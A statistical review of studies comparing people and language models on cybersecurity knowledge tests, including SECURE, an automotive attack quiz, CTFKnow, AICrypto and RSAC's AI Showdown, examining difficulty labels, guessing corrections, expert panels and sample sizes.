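The two levels come from the prompt the researchers used to generate questions. For MAET and CWET, they gave GPT-4o the address of a catalog page and asked for up to five questions for "novices" and up to five for "experts." The novice questions were supposed to cover fundamental concepts, while the expert questions were supposed to cover advanced details, problem-solving and implications. GPT-4o returned each question with its answer, an explanation and the requested level, which was not based on how people performed on the question.

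The researchers compared the labels with models' answers, but not with people's. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy on expert questions was 2.31% higher than on novice questions in CWET and 5.44% lower in KCV. The researchers interpret the CWET result as evidence that models can excel even in specialized areas, but the result would have been much the same if the labels were unrelated to difficulty.

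Both differences could also be due to chance. If each label covered half of a set, and questions' average scores across the models had a standard deviation of 30 points, randomly assigned labels would produce gaps of up to about 4 points on CWET and 5.5 on KCV 95% of the time.

The 14 participants' answers, up to 1,050 in total, would have allowed at least a rough check of the labels against human performance, but the paper doesn't break the answers down by label. The copy on Hugging Face omits the labels, so its users can't test them on new participants.

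A classroom study later ran this check on a larger scale. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, An and Wang (2026) asked two language models to write equal numbers of easy, medium and hard multiple-choice questions for data science courses. Fifty-four students gave 7,888 answers to 311 of these questions. The correlation between the requested difficulty and the share of wrong answers was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The "hard" questions were longer and contained more numbers, but they were not noticeably harder for students.

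In that study, every student who answered chose the right option on about 70% of the questions. These questions tied for easiest, which limits how well any difficulty labels could correlate with the results. But if the three levels were equally common among the questions used, perfect labels could still have reached a correlation of about 0.8, so the ties alone don't explain a result of 0.06. Random error probably also lowered the correlation, since each question had only about 25 answers.

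Language models may have trouble judging question difficulty because they can answer most of the questions easily. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to sort 1,443 college admission questions into easy, medium and hard. All of them had trouble recognizing the hard ones, and GPT-5.4, one of the most capable models in the study, tended to underestimate difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) likewise found that larger models were not reliably better at estimating difficulty. It attributes this to models' inability to suppress their knowledge well enough to imitate a struggling student.

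However, in *From Model to Classroom* (2025), which tested generated questions in Portuguese, experts and students also gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions that models rated as more difficult. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o, the model that wrote SECURE's questions. Asking a model for a given difficulty may therefore work for some subjects and prompts. But no one has shown that it worked for SECURE, so a high score on its "expert" questions isn't evidence of expert-level knowledge.

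### Twenty-five questions about attacks on cars

Scarano and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write questions, based on the threat matrix of the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC), through which carmakers and suppliers share information about attacks. The matrix catalogs published attacks, such as one in which a security lab took remote control of a component in Lexus cars. The researchers sorted this material into 16 groups and had GPT-4o write five four-option and five true/false questions for each. They discarded 135 of the 160 questions as ambiguous or wrong and edited the other 25.

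That is a rejection rate of 84%, whereas SECURE's reviewers removed between 2.9% and 6.9% of the questions in each set. The automotive questions were harder to write because they had to address whether an attack would work in a realistic setting and what it would do. The researchers also needed only enough questions for a short survey. Still, the same model wrote both tests, and the large difference suggests that a stricter review of SECURE would have removed many more questions.

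The 17 respondents averaged 64.7% on the final 25 questions, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from about 56% to 73%. Five models averaged 91.2%.

### Correcting the automotive scores for guessing

More than half of this test is true/false, which makes the raw scores look better than they are. With ten four-option questions and 15 true/false ones, blind guessing gives on average

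10 × 0.25 + 15 × 0.5 = 10 right answers

This is 40% of 25, and it is also exactly what the lowest-scoring respondent got. The corrected score for the average respondent is

(64.7 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 41%

The same calculation for the others gives:

| | Right answers out of 25 | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 96% | 93% |
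| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 92% | 87% |
| Three best respondents | 23 each | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 80% | 67% |
| Average of the five models | 22.8 | 91.2% | 85% |
| Average respondent | 16.2 | 64.7% | 41% |
| Lowest respondent | 10 | 40% | 0% |

The gap between the two averages grows from 26.5 points to 44.

This shortcut assumes that a test taker knows the same share of answers in both formats. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives a version that scores each question separately. A right answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 1/(C − 1) points, where C is the number of options. The penalty is therefore a third of a point on a four-option question and a full point on a true/false question.

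The exact corrected score depends on how people's mistakes were split between four-option and true/false questions, which Scarano and colleagues don't report. The average respondent got 8.8 questions wrong, assuming no one left any blank. If all the mistakes were on four-option questions, the corrected score would be 53%, and if all were on true/false questions, it would be 29%. The equivalent range for the average model is 82% to 88%, so the models' average is far higher regardless of how the mistakes were split.

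The corrected score of 41% is safer to read as a position on a scale, with the average respondent about two-fifths of the way from blind guessing to a perfect score and the average model more than four-fifths of the way. It doesn't mean that the average respondent knew 41% of the answers, because the correction ignores partial knowledge. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the correction's all-or-nothing assumption "usually totally implausible." Frary adds that corrected scores don't estimate what people would get on a test without answer options.

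### What "expert" means in the automotive study

Of the 17 respondents, whom Scarano and colleagues describe as domain experts, eight rated their automotive expertise as low, four as medium and five as high or very high. Twelve rated their general cybersecurity expertise as high or very high. The researchers also call the group well balanced between academia and industry, but they report 12 academics and five people from industry. The human average therefore mostly reflects the answers of security researchers rather than automotive specialists.

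Their lack of automotive experience probably lowered the average, but it can't explain all of the models' lead. Scores by level of expertise are available only for the three best respondents, who rated their automotive expertise as low, medium and very high, but the published mean, standard deviation and top scores limit how well the other specialists could have done. The nine people with at least medium expertise averaged at most about 76%, and the five with high or very high expertise averaged at most about 81%. Both limits assume a very favorable split of the scores, so the true averages are probably lower. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, scored 80%, and the other four scored at least 88%.

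Some respondents did much better than these averages. The three best tied with DeepSeek-V3 and beat both OpenAI models. One was a senior industry expert with low automotive but very high cybersecurity expertise. Another, a junior industry expert with less than three years' experience, was the only respondent who claimed very high automotive expertise. Years of experience would have been a poor way to find the best respondents on this test, since SECURE's five-year threshold would have excluded this person.

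One of the OpenAI models they beat was GPT-4o, which had drafted the questions. It missed three of the edited versions and came fourth of five models, so drafting the questions gave it no obvious advantage, though it might have scored even lower on questions from another source. SECURE also used GPT-4o to write questions but did not test it on them. SECURE did test GPT-4-turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, which it calls ChatGPT-4. That model scored highest on MAET and KCV and second highest on CWET.

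### Mixed panels, specialized questions

Both studies gave specialized questions to a mix of students, academics and practitioners, and neither matched people to questions in their own specialty. Scarano and colleagues asked participants about their automotive expertise but gave everyone the same test. SECURE's participants worked or studied in security, but the paper doesn't report whether any of them had experience with industrial control systems, which a security analyst may never have worked with.

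Suppose a test covers five specialties equally, and a panel has one specialist in each. Every panelist gets 95% right in their own specialty and 65% in the other four, so each averages 71% over the whole test. A model that scores 90% in every specialty would beat every panelist by 19 points overall, even though it scores below the specialist in each one. If each panelist answered only questions from their own specialty, as in studies that match experts to questions, the panel would average 95% and beat the model.

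The five automotive specialists probably did not score high enough for such a reversal, at least on those 25 questions. Five people are too few to represent the specialty, but their individual results would still be more informative than the average of all 17. Scarano and colleagues already have each respondent's answers and self-ratings, and could publish them together without running another survey. They also plan a larger study with a more carefully chosen range of experts. For SECURE, the researchers would first have to find out which of their 14 participants, if any, had worked on industrial control systems.

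## Capture-the-flag players and cryptographers: people tested on more than multiple choice

The people tested in CyberMetric, SECURE and the automotive study only chose answers from a list or judged statements true or false. A test taker can do that by recognizing the right answer without being able to produce it, and language models may benefit from this more than people do. Two studies provide evidence on this by comparing people and models on both multiple choice and tasks without answer options.

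Both use material from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which players solve security puzzles such as breaking a badly designed cipher or exploiting a deliberately vulnerable website. Each puzzle hides a string of text, called the flag, and players score points by recovering it.

### The same questions with and without options

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTFKnow, a benchmark built from 1,084 write-ups in which players explain how they solved a challenge. GPT-4 extracted up to two pieces of technical knowledge from each write-up and turned each into a four-option question. Another model, DeepSeek, screened the results at both stages, which left 1,996 questions. The researchers then made an open-ended version of every question by deleting the options and changing "which of the below" to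 "what."

The two versions cover the same content, so a difference between the scores comes from the format and the grading. Grading is the harder part, because the best of four options can be a poor model answer for the open-ended version. One question describes a system that runs an attacker's commands but reveals only whether each one succeeded, and asks how to find out whether any file name begins with f. The correct option lists the files, keeps the names beginning with f, counts them, and searches the count for the digit 1, so it fails if there are two such files. Searching the list for names beginning with f would work for any number of files, and a grader who compares answers with the official one has to notice that.

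### Five players with a minute per question

Ji and colleagues invited five undergraduate-level CTF players to answer a sample of the questions, partly to check their quality and partly to provide a human score for comparison. Each player had 120 minutes for 90 single-choice and 30 open-ended questions, an average of one minute each. A player who spent two minutes on each open-ended question would have had 40 seconds for each single-choice question.

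That is very little time to work out and type a command. The researchers say CTF players often search the web or their own notes during a contest because there are too many technical details to remember. They don't say whether the five could do so here, but there was hardly time for it.

The players' scores show that the questions weren't trivial, but a low average could result from faulty questions as well as hard ones. Two of the researchers did a better check of quality by manually comparing 323 of the knowledge points and questions with the original write-ups, and they found slight inaccuracies in only two.

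These are the scores, with the single-choice results also corrected for guessing:

| | Single-choice | Corrected for guessing | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five players | 63.3% | 51% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 84% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 82% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.9% | 81% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.2% | 72% | 35.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.2% | 72% | 30.4% |

On single-choice questions, all five models beat the players' average by at least 15 points. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo still lead by 18 and 19 points, but Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 lead by only four and three, and Mixtral is two points behind.

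The most striking case is Llama 3, which matches the two GPT-4 models when questions include answer options but scores about 14 points lower than either when they don't. A benchmark with only single-choice questions would not have shown this gap.

Guessing explains only part of the drop between formats. In *HumanVQA*, correcting for chance brought people's scores on two formats to within three points of each other. Here, the players still score 18 points higher with options than without after the correction, so the options must have helped in other ways, or the written answers were graded strictly. A player who can't recall a command may still recognize it among the options, or may see why the other three would fail.

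GPT-4-Turbo appears to depend on the options more than the players do if the loss is measured in points, but not if it is measured as a share of the corrected single-choice score. It drops 29 points from that score, compared with the players' 18, but it also starts much higher, and both keep about 64%. GPT-4o keeps 60%, and the other three models keep between 42% and 49%, so the weaker models clearly lose a larger share than the players do.

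### Different graders for people and models

GPT-4-Turbo graded the models' open-ended answers, including its own. It was supposed to accept an answer only if it would have the same effect as the official one without any changes. The researchers graded the players' answers by hand because they found that the players' brevity could bias a model grader. Hand grading could raise the players' score if human graders are more willing to accept a terse answer that is basically right, or lower it if they are stricter than GPT-4-Turbo.

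To check for self-favoring, the researchers had another model, Qwen, regrade GPT-4-Turbo's answers. Qwen gave them 55.3%, slightly more than the 51.9% GPT-4-Turbo had given itself, which suggests that GPT-4-Turbo didn't inflate its own score. But Qwen didn't regrade the other models, so it may be a more lenient grader, and GPT-4-Turbo could still have scored Llama 3 and Mixtral too low. Having one person grade a sample of everyone's answers, without knowing who wrote them, would settle both questions.

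The players also answered a different mix of questions from the full CTFKnow benchmark. Their open-ended scores in the six subject categories are all multiples of 4%, which fits five players each answering five questions per category. Cryptography, where they scored only 16%, would then make up a sixth of their test, but it makes up almost a third of CTFKnow. Weighting their category scores to match the full benchmark lowers their open-ended average from 32.7% to 30.3%, level with Mixtral, so the mix makes little difference.

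The small number of players matters more. Ji and colleagues don't report how much the five players' scores varied. Suppose the scores had a standard deviation of 10 points in each format, and the share of players who answered correctly had a standard deviation of 30 points across the open-ended questions. The 95% margin of error would then be about 12 points for the single-choice average and 15 points for the open-ended one. All five models' leads exceed the margin on single-choice questions, but only the two GPT-4 models' leads exceed it on open-ended questions, and only slightly.

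Even then, the result applies to undergraduate-level players working at high speed. The paper calls them "human experts," but it contains no evidence of how experienced CTF players would do.

CTFKnow also has a better measure of difficulty than the labels SECURE requested in a prompt. Contest organizers give harder challenges more points, and Ji and colleagues divided each challenge's points by the highest number in the same contest. GPT-4o correctly answered nearly 80% of the open-ended questions from the easiest challenges, but only about 45% of those from the hardest. Llama 3's accuracy varied least, but it still differed by more than ten percentage points. So the challenges that organizers considered harder for people were also harder for models, at least when the models had to write the answer. The researchers did not publish the players' results by difficulty, and 150 written answers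 in total would be too few to show much.

### Cryptographers who had reviewed the questions

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with specialists, a stronger baseline than undergraduates. The latest version of this cryptography benchmark has 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 CTF challenges and 30 proof problems, in which the test taker must prove a mathematical statement about, for example, the security of an encryption scheme. The multiple-choice questions come from university exams and online practice sets. The researchers reworded them and changed the numbers so that models couldn't rely on having seen them before.

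The expert panel was an assistant professor who teaches cryptography, four PhD students in the field and two undergraduates in cybersecurity. All seven co-wrote the paper. The three PhD students who took the multiple-choice test had also reviewed its questions and graded the models' proofs.

They could use one textbook and a simple calculator, and had up to 12 hours with breaks. That is about five minutes per question, five times as long as the CTFKnow players had. The models had no calculator, and two of them got a question wrong because they miscalculated 44² modulo 187.

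The best of the three students answered 127 questions correctly (94.1%). The paper doesn't report the students' average, but subtracting the human scores on the other two formats from the combined human score of 267.0 out of 300 gives 91.8%, or about 124 questions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 132 correctly (97.8%), and the weakest of the 17 models answered 114 (84.4%).

The best of the three students got 127 and the average was about 124, so the other two must have averaged about 122.5. With so few students, the 95% margin for the mean is wide, somewhere between 5 and 10 points depending on how far apart those two were. The gap between o3 and the mean is 6 points, which might or might not be significant.

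o3's lead over the best student is not statistically significant. o3 made three mistakes and the student made eight, a difference for which Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.22. McNemar's test could give a lower value, but it would be at least 0.06, even if the student missed all three questions that o3 missed.

The students helped review the questions, which probably raised their scores. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the review came before or after the test. If it came before, the students could have remembered some of the answers. If it came after, they could have had questions they found ambiguous corrected, perhaps in line with their own answers. Either way, cryptographers who had never seen the questions would probably have scored somewhat lower, and o3's lead over them would have been larger.

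Even with a textbook and plenty of time, people who had reviewed the test still missed at least eight questions each. Wang and colleagues mention two possible reasons, neither of which is a problem for a model. Cryptographers specialize, while the questions range from classical ciphers to the mathematics behind modern ones, and answering so many questions is tiring.

### Contest leaders and top students

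For the CTF challenges and proofs, Wang and colleagues didn't test the panel. They took the human scores from existing records:

| Format | People | Human score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Three PhD students | 91.8% | 97.8% (o3) |
| CTF challenges | Top ten entrants in each contest | 81.2% | 56.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Proofs | Top five students in each exam | 94.0% | 85.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

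The models score 6 points above the humans on multiple choice, but 25 points below them on CTF challenges and almost 9 below on proofs. PhD students took one test, contest leaders another, and the best students in a course the third, so these gaps don't establish that models are better than cryptographers at recognizing answers but worse at producing them. In CTFKnow, by contrast, the same five players answered both kinds of question.

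The last two groups also have an advantage over the PhD students, because the researchers chose them for doing well on the same challenges and exams that supply the human score. Part of any top score is luck, so they would probably do a little worse on a fresh set. More importantly, the top ten entrants in an international contest are far better than typical players, and many entrants are teams. The models might well have beaten the average entrant. An automated solver that Ji and colleagues entered in picoCTF 2024, a contest run by Carnegie Mellon University, solved only 19 of 46 challenges, yet ranked in the top 24% of almost 7,000 teams.

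These records have advantages too. Lack of effort, a worry with volunteers, is hardly an issue because the contestants wanted to win and the students wanted a good grade. CTF scoring also leaves little doubt, since a flag is either right or wrong.

The human CTF score covers only the 100 challenges for which Wang and colleagues found scoreboards, while the models attempted all 150. This difference can't plausibly account for the gap in scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 84 challenges in total. To match the contest leaders, it would have had to solve at least 81 of those 100, which would mean it solved no more than three of the other 50.

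A more serious difficulty is that a CTF challenge tests much more than knowledge. The model has to read code, write an attack, run it and fix whatever goes wrong. Ji and colleagues examined logs from earlier CTF benchmarks and found that models often knew the right technique but lacked a tool, couldn't install a software library or failed to debug their script. A low CTF score is therefore weak evidence that a model only recognizes answers. The proofs are a cleaner comparison because they need no tools. The best models matched or slightly surpassed the top students on routine proofs about encryption, but fell well behind on problems that called for an unusual construction.

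AICrypto supports the fairly narrow claim that the best models of 2025 knew textbook cryptography at least as well as three PhD students in the field, but were not yet as good at using it as contest leaders or top students. CTFKnow is better evidence on the effect of format, although its players were less expert. The GPT-4 models in CTFKnow kept a lead when they had to write the answers, while the other three models had almost none.

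### Newer models

The human lead on CTF challenges and proofs is probably out of date. In *Do Agent Architectures Matter for Crypto CTFs?*, Voet (2026) tested OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 on 74 AICrypto challenges that can be solved without contacting a server. It solved 29.7% to 35.1% of them, depending on how the software around the model organized its work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher, at 56%, but Wang and colleagues allowed three attempts of up to 100 steps, whereas Voet allowed one attempt of up to 30 steps and 30 minutes. In Voet's simplest setup, which allowed no second try after a failed script, most failures were coding errors such as calls to functions that don't exist.

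Work outside benchmarks is a better sign of how far models have come. Leichter (2026) reported in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* that in July 2026 an Anthropic model found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, and an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for resisting quantum computers. Finding new attacks on serious ciphers is research, and it is much harder than solving most contest puzzles.

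Researchers could update these comparisons without new human participants, because the scoreboards and exam results already exist. They could run current models on the same challenges and proofs under the original limits. They could also report results for just the 100 challenges with human scores, and compare the models with entrants further down the scoreboard as well as with the top ten.

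## The RSAC quiz: 279 conference attendees

RSAC runs a large annual security conference in San Francisco. At the 2025 conference, 279 attendees played a timed quiz called AI Showdown and answered about nine questions each. The cryptographers in AICrypto, by contrast, had up to 12 hours for 135 questions. AI Showdown has 625 four-option questions in 21 categories, and RSAC also gave it to 39 language models. According to RSAC's *Human Experts Can’t Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition*, people got nearly 33% of their answers wrong, and the models did better in all 21 categories.

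RSAC calls this the largest human baseline in cybersecurity. That is true of the number of people, which is about ten times CyberMetric's, but the number of answers is only 9% higher:

| Test | People | Items | Human answers | Answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSAC quiz | 279 | 625 | 2,439 | 4 |
| CyberMetric-80 | 28 | 80 | 2,240 | 28 |
| SECURE | 14 | 75 | 1,050 | 14 |
| Automotive study | 17 | 25 | 425 | 17 |
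| AICrypto, multiple choice | 3 | 135 | 405 | 3 |

The counts for the other four tests assume that everyone answered every question, and the RSAC row assumes that the game used all 625.

RSAC's *Research Publications* lists a paper on the benchmark, "Know-It-All?: A Human-Calibrated LLM Benchmark for Cybersecurity Knowledge," by Athanasios Theocharis, Armin Buescher and six colleagues, but gives no date or venue. The paper's text does not appear to be online, so the available details come from two short posts on RSAC's website, which omit much of the method.

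### Who wrote the questions and set their difficulty

According to Sanchez in *Inside the AI Showdown Challenge by RSAC Labs*, language models wrote and judged the questions. Human experts then reviewed the results to remove any questions that had no factual basis.

Sanchez doesn't name the models or explain how they judged. If the judges or closely related models were among the 39, the screening could have inflated their scores, as it could have in CyberMetric. This inflation is unlikely to explain the overall result, since 36 models beat the human average.

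RSAC describes the questions as "difficulty-calibrated." Sanchez says the team used the pipeline to categorize questions by difficulty and complexity, and then turned the benchmark into a game. The difficulty categories therefore seem to have been set before anyone played. Sanchez doesn't say whether they reflect the judges' opinions, the share of models that failed each question, or the experts' views.

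The paper's title uses a different term, "human-calibrated," which has no fixed meaning. In *NeuroState-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 144 tasks for AI agents, it refers to people's ratings of difficulty. The researchers collected 216 annotations and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which easy tasks averaged 0.45, medium tasks 0.61 and hard tasks 0.81. These ratings measure how hard the tasks looked to people, which may differ from how many people would fail them.

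*GRACE* (2025), a quiz benchmark that compares the calibration of models and people, uses the word in yet another sense. It counts a test taker as well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right about 80% of the time when they are 80% sure. For RSAC's benchmark, "human-calibrated" may only mean that it comes with an average human score. Saying that people's answers had established how hard each question is would be a much stronger claim.

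### The models' lead

The human average was about 67%, or 56% after correction for guessing. Its precision depends on how much players' underlying accuracy and questions' difficulty varied, which RSAC doesn't report. If the standard deviations were 15 points for players and 20 for questions, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points either way. It would be wider if a few keen players gave a large share of the answers.

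Sanchez gives the human average as 70%. Sampling error can't explain the difference if both figures come from the same answers. One figure may be rounded, or one may be the average over all answers and the other the average of the players' or categories' scores. The posts may also cover slightly different sets of players, since the game was available online through RSAC's membership platform.

The models' lead is much larger than this discrepancy. They did worst on open source tools, where they failed 17% of the time, so they averaged at least 83% overall, at least 13 to 16 points ahead of the players. Sanchez reports that the models answered almost all the questions correctly.

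RSAC emphasizes that people failed 19% of the time in law, their best category, while the models failed 17% of the time in their worst. This two-point difference is too small to mean much. If law received 116 answers, the average for a category, the 95% interval for its failure rate would be about 13% to 27%. But the comparison is also unusually demanding for the models, because it sets people's best category against the models' worst. Sanchez reports that people were wrong nearly half the time in mobile and IoT security (phones and internet-connected devices). The models led by more than 30 points there, since their failure rate was at most 17% in any category.

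The differences between categories are probably at least partly real. If people had a 67% chance of answering correctly in every category, 21 scores based on 116 answers each would typically span about 16 percentage points. The actual span is about 31 points, from roughly 50% in mobile and IoT security to 81% in law. Some of the spread could still come from uneven numbers of answers, or from some categories attracting stronger players than others.

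Only three models did worse than the human average. Two were very small versions of Alibaba's Qwen, with about half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The third, llama-7b, from the first generation of Meta's Llama, had the highest failure rate of all 39 models. RSAC classed it as medium-sized and had expected the smallest models to do worst. Llama-7b may have done badly because Meta trained it to continue text rather than follow instructions, so it might not have given a clear answer even when it had the relevant knowledge.

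The count of 36 winners out of 39 depends heavily on which models RSAC included. Adding ten more tiny models that lost would have made it 36 out of 49, without changing the scores of people or the leading models. The size of each model's lead is more informative, and a full list of the models' scores would show it.

### Four answers per item

If the game used all 625 questions, each received an average of 3.9 answers. For an item that 67% of players would get right, the standard error of the observed share with four answers is

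√(0.67 × 0.33/4) = 0.235

or 23.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is wider still. Suppose every item were equally hard, with a 67% chance of success, and four players answered each. This is roughly what the results would look like, with Wilson's interval for each:

| Right answers out of 4 | Expected number of items | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 126 | 51% to 100% |
| 3 | 248 | 30% to 95% |
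| 2 | 183 | 15% to 85% |
| 1 | 60 | 5% to 70% |
| 0 | 7 | 0% to 49% |

Taken at face value, these results would make the top 126 items look very easy and the bottom 67 very hard, although all 625 are equally difficult. Items in the real quiz surely differ in difficulty, but four answers per item can't reliably show which are hard.

A more sophisticated model doesn't solve the problem. With four answers per item, a Rasch model would estimate an item's difficulty with a standard error of about 1.06 units, even if the players' abilities were already known. One unit is the difference between an item that a person has a 50% chance of getting right and one that they have a 73% chance of getting right. The abilities would also be uncertain, since each player answered only about nine questions.

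Some questions probably received fewer than four answers. If the game picked questions at random and every category was equally popular, about 13 questions would have no answers and another 49 would have just one. In an unpopular category with only 40 answers for its 30 or so questions, about eight would have none. Using fewer questions would help, but even with ten per category, each would have only about 12 answers and a standard error of 14 points.

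RSAC would need about 85 answers to measure one item's difficulty to within 10 points either way. Measuring all 625 items would take about 53,000 answers, or about 6,000 players if they answered as many questions each as players did in 2025. About 44,000 people attended the conference that year, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so about one attendee in seven would have to play. Fewer than one in 150 did in 2025.

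The existing answers could still show whether people score lower on questions labeled as harder. If the questions were split evenly among three difficulty levels, each level would have about 800 answers, enough to detect a gap of roughly six percentage points between the easy and hard questions. This check would be useful because the labels matched students' results poorly in An and Wang's classroom study. RSAC's posts don't break down the human scores by difficulty.

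Four answers per question can also help find errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong and only 10% of players choose the option it lists, the chance that all four are marked wrong is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Reviewing every question on which all four players were marked wrong would therefore catch about two-thirds of such errors. The list would also include some sound questions, perhaps 30 if the questions' difficulty had a standard deviation of 20 points, but a specialist could check it in a day or two. The review would miss errors where most players chose the key's wrong option.

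### Nine answers per player

The title of RSAC's post states that human experts can't beat most of the models, but the quiz shows this only for the human average. It can't show how many individuals would beat a model on the full set of questions.

Nine answers are too few to tell a strong player from a lucky one. If all 279 players had a 67% chance of answering each of nine questions correctly, about eight would get a perfect score by luck. A player with a perfect score might know nearly everything in the quiz, but the score is also compatible, at the 95% level, with a true accuracy of only 70%.

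At the end of the game, players could see whether they had beaten the models. Some probably had, at least on the few questions they answered. RSAC doesn't report how many, and the number would be weak evidence of skill. It would be better to invite the highest scorers back for a longer test on new questions, where their luck on the first quiz wouldn't carry over.

### Who played and which categories they chose

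The 279 players were about 0.6% of the people at the conference. A random sample of that size would give a fairly precise average for attendees, but these players volunteered. People who choose to play a security quiz may be more confident than other attendees, or have more free time between talks. RSAC acknowledges that the players were a convenience sample, not a random sample of practitioners.

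RSAC supports its description of the players as experts by citing the 49% of conference attendees overall who report at least ten years' experience. That figure comes from the 2026 conference, a year after the quiz, and nobody outside RSAC knows whether the players were similar. The post describes this as cybersecurity experience in the main text but as industry experience in a footnote. Industry experience could include years spent selling security products or managing a company that makes them.

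The missing information matters because veterans may have scored well above the average. Suppose people with at least ten years' experience led the rest by 14 points, about the same gap as in CyberMetric. They would have averaged about 74% if they made up 49% of the players, or about 78% if they made up 20%. Both figures are below the models' minimum of 83%, so the models would probably still lead the veterans, but by a considerably smaller margin.

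Players also chose their categories, which could have given them an advantage that the panels in SECURE and the automotive study lacked. A privacy lawyer could choose law or privacy and avoid cloud security. If most players chose their own specialties, the models' lead over them is more impressive than the same lead over a mixed panel answering everything. But players might equally have picked unfamiliar categories out of curiosity. The near-50% failure rate in mobile and IoT security suggests that the players who chose it weren't specialists, unless the questions were unusually hard or faulty.

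The overall human average also depends on which categories were popular, whereas the models presumably answered all 625 questions. If a tenth of the answers had been in mobile and IoT security instead of law, the human average would have been about three points lower. RSAC could remove this effect by giving the 21 categories equal weight in both the human and model averages. It would also need to know the players' jobs to find out whether specialists did better.

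### Playing against the clock

Each question had a time limit, and players lost more points the longer they took. Sanchez explains that the penalty made the game more competitive, reflected the speed of language models, and tested whether people could answer by instinct, for instance by spotting keywords. Players often chose multi-factor authentication (MFA) when it was an option. MFA requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Most people in security know it and consider it good practice.

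That instinct can mislead them. Suppose a question asks how to lock out an attacker who has stolen the session token from someone's browser, the piece of data that keeps the person logged in. MFA sounds reasonable, but the person has already passed that check, so the token may let the attacker in without another one. The better answer is to cancel the session. A player with time to think might work this out, while one in a hurry might choose MFA. (This question is invented, and Sanchez doesn't report how often MFA was the wrong choice.)

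When a quiz penalizes slow answers, players can score higher by answering sooner, even if they are less accurate. RSAC's posts don't include the exact scoring rules, but suppose a right answer is worth 100 points minus 2 for every second, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. A player who has a 60% chance of being right after 10 seconds can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 points. If another 15 seconds of thought would raise the chance to 75%, the expected score falls to 0.75 × 50 = 37.5. Waiting would raise the expected score only if the chance of being right rose above 96%. A player trying to reach the top of the leaderboard would therefore answer after 10 seconds and get more questions wrong.

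RSAC's failure rate presumably counts wrong answers rather than lost points, so slow answers don't lower the human average directly. The incentive to hurry probably does. It is also unclear whether RSAC counted timeouts as wrong answers. If it did, and players timed out on 10% of questions, their accuracy on the questions they answered would be 74% instead of 67%.

*GRACE* also scored people in a live competition, but its rules give them a reason to wait. The clues to each question appear one after another, and a player can answer at any point. In one example, GPT-4o answered too early and lost 5 points for a wrong answer, while a human team waited for more clues and earned 10 for a right one. If those points are the only consequences, players can expect to gain from answering only when their chance of being right is above one in three. Players who aren't sure can do better by waiting, as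 they could at work when the situation isn't urgent.

The time limit also helps by leaving participants little time to ask a chatbot or search the web, which was a concern with CyberMetric's unsupervised questionnaire. A short game with a leaderboard gives people a reason to try, and nine questions are too few to tire them. The quiz may therefore be a good measure of what people can recognize quickly, but a poor measure of what they know when they have time to think.

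No one has measured how much the time pressure lowered the scores. In *HumanVQA*, a change in viewing conditions shifted people's average score by 14 points. An increase of that size would raise the RSAC players' average to about 81%, close to the lowest model score, 83%. The average model's lead could then be quite small, although the best models would presumably still be well ahead. RSAC could measure the effect at a future conference by turning off the clock for a random half of the players. With about 140 people in each half, an effect of more than about five points would probably be detectable.

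### Recognition, recall and forgetting

RSAC cautions that choosing one of four options requires recognition rather than recall, and that language models are best at recognizing patterns. It also asked the models the same questions without options and found that accuracy "drops substantially," but it doesn't give the size of the drop or any human score for comparison. People would almost certainly do worse without options too, as the CTFKnow players did, so the models' lead could shrink, stay the same or grow.

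The researchers add that practitioners' problems are seldom as clear as a well-designed multiple-choice question, and they don't conclude that models can replace security experts. They recommend that experienced people use a model with web search to look up things they once knew, but warn that a model will give the wrong answer if its training data contains more wrong answers than right ones.

This is sensible advice, but the quiz provides only indirect evidence for it. The models' high scores suggest that they could supply many of the facts people missed. But none of the players used a model, so the study can't show whether they would have asked the right question or noticed a bad answer. A wrong answer also doesn't show that a player had forgotten something, because the player may never have learned it, or may have known it and clicked too soon. RSAC could begin to separate these cases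 by showing players their missed questions again without a time limit, before revealing the answers, and asking whether they had ever studied the subject.

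## CyberCertBench: a pass mark in place of people

*CyberCertBench*, which researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published in April 2026, compares models with a "human expert baseline" of 80%. Unlike in the RSAC quiz, no people answered questions to set this baseline. It is the figure the researchers give as the typical pass mark for professional certification exams.

Besides the CyberMetric and MMLU questions, the benchmark has four sets of its own, with 437 items in total. The largest covers Cisco's networking exams. Two come from exams by Fortinet, a firewall maker. The NSE set covers configuring Fortinet's products, and the ICS/SCADA set mostly covers general industrial control concepts. The fourth set tests knowledge of ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing industrial control systems.

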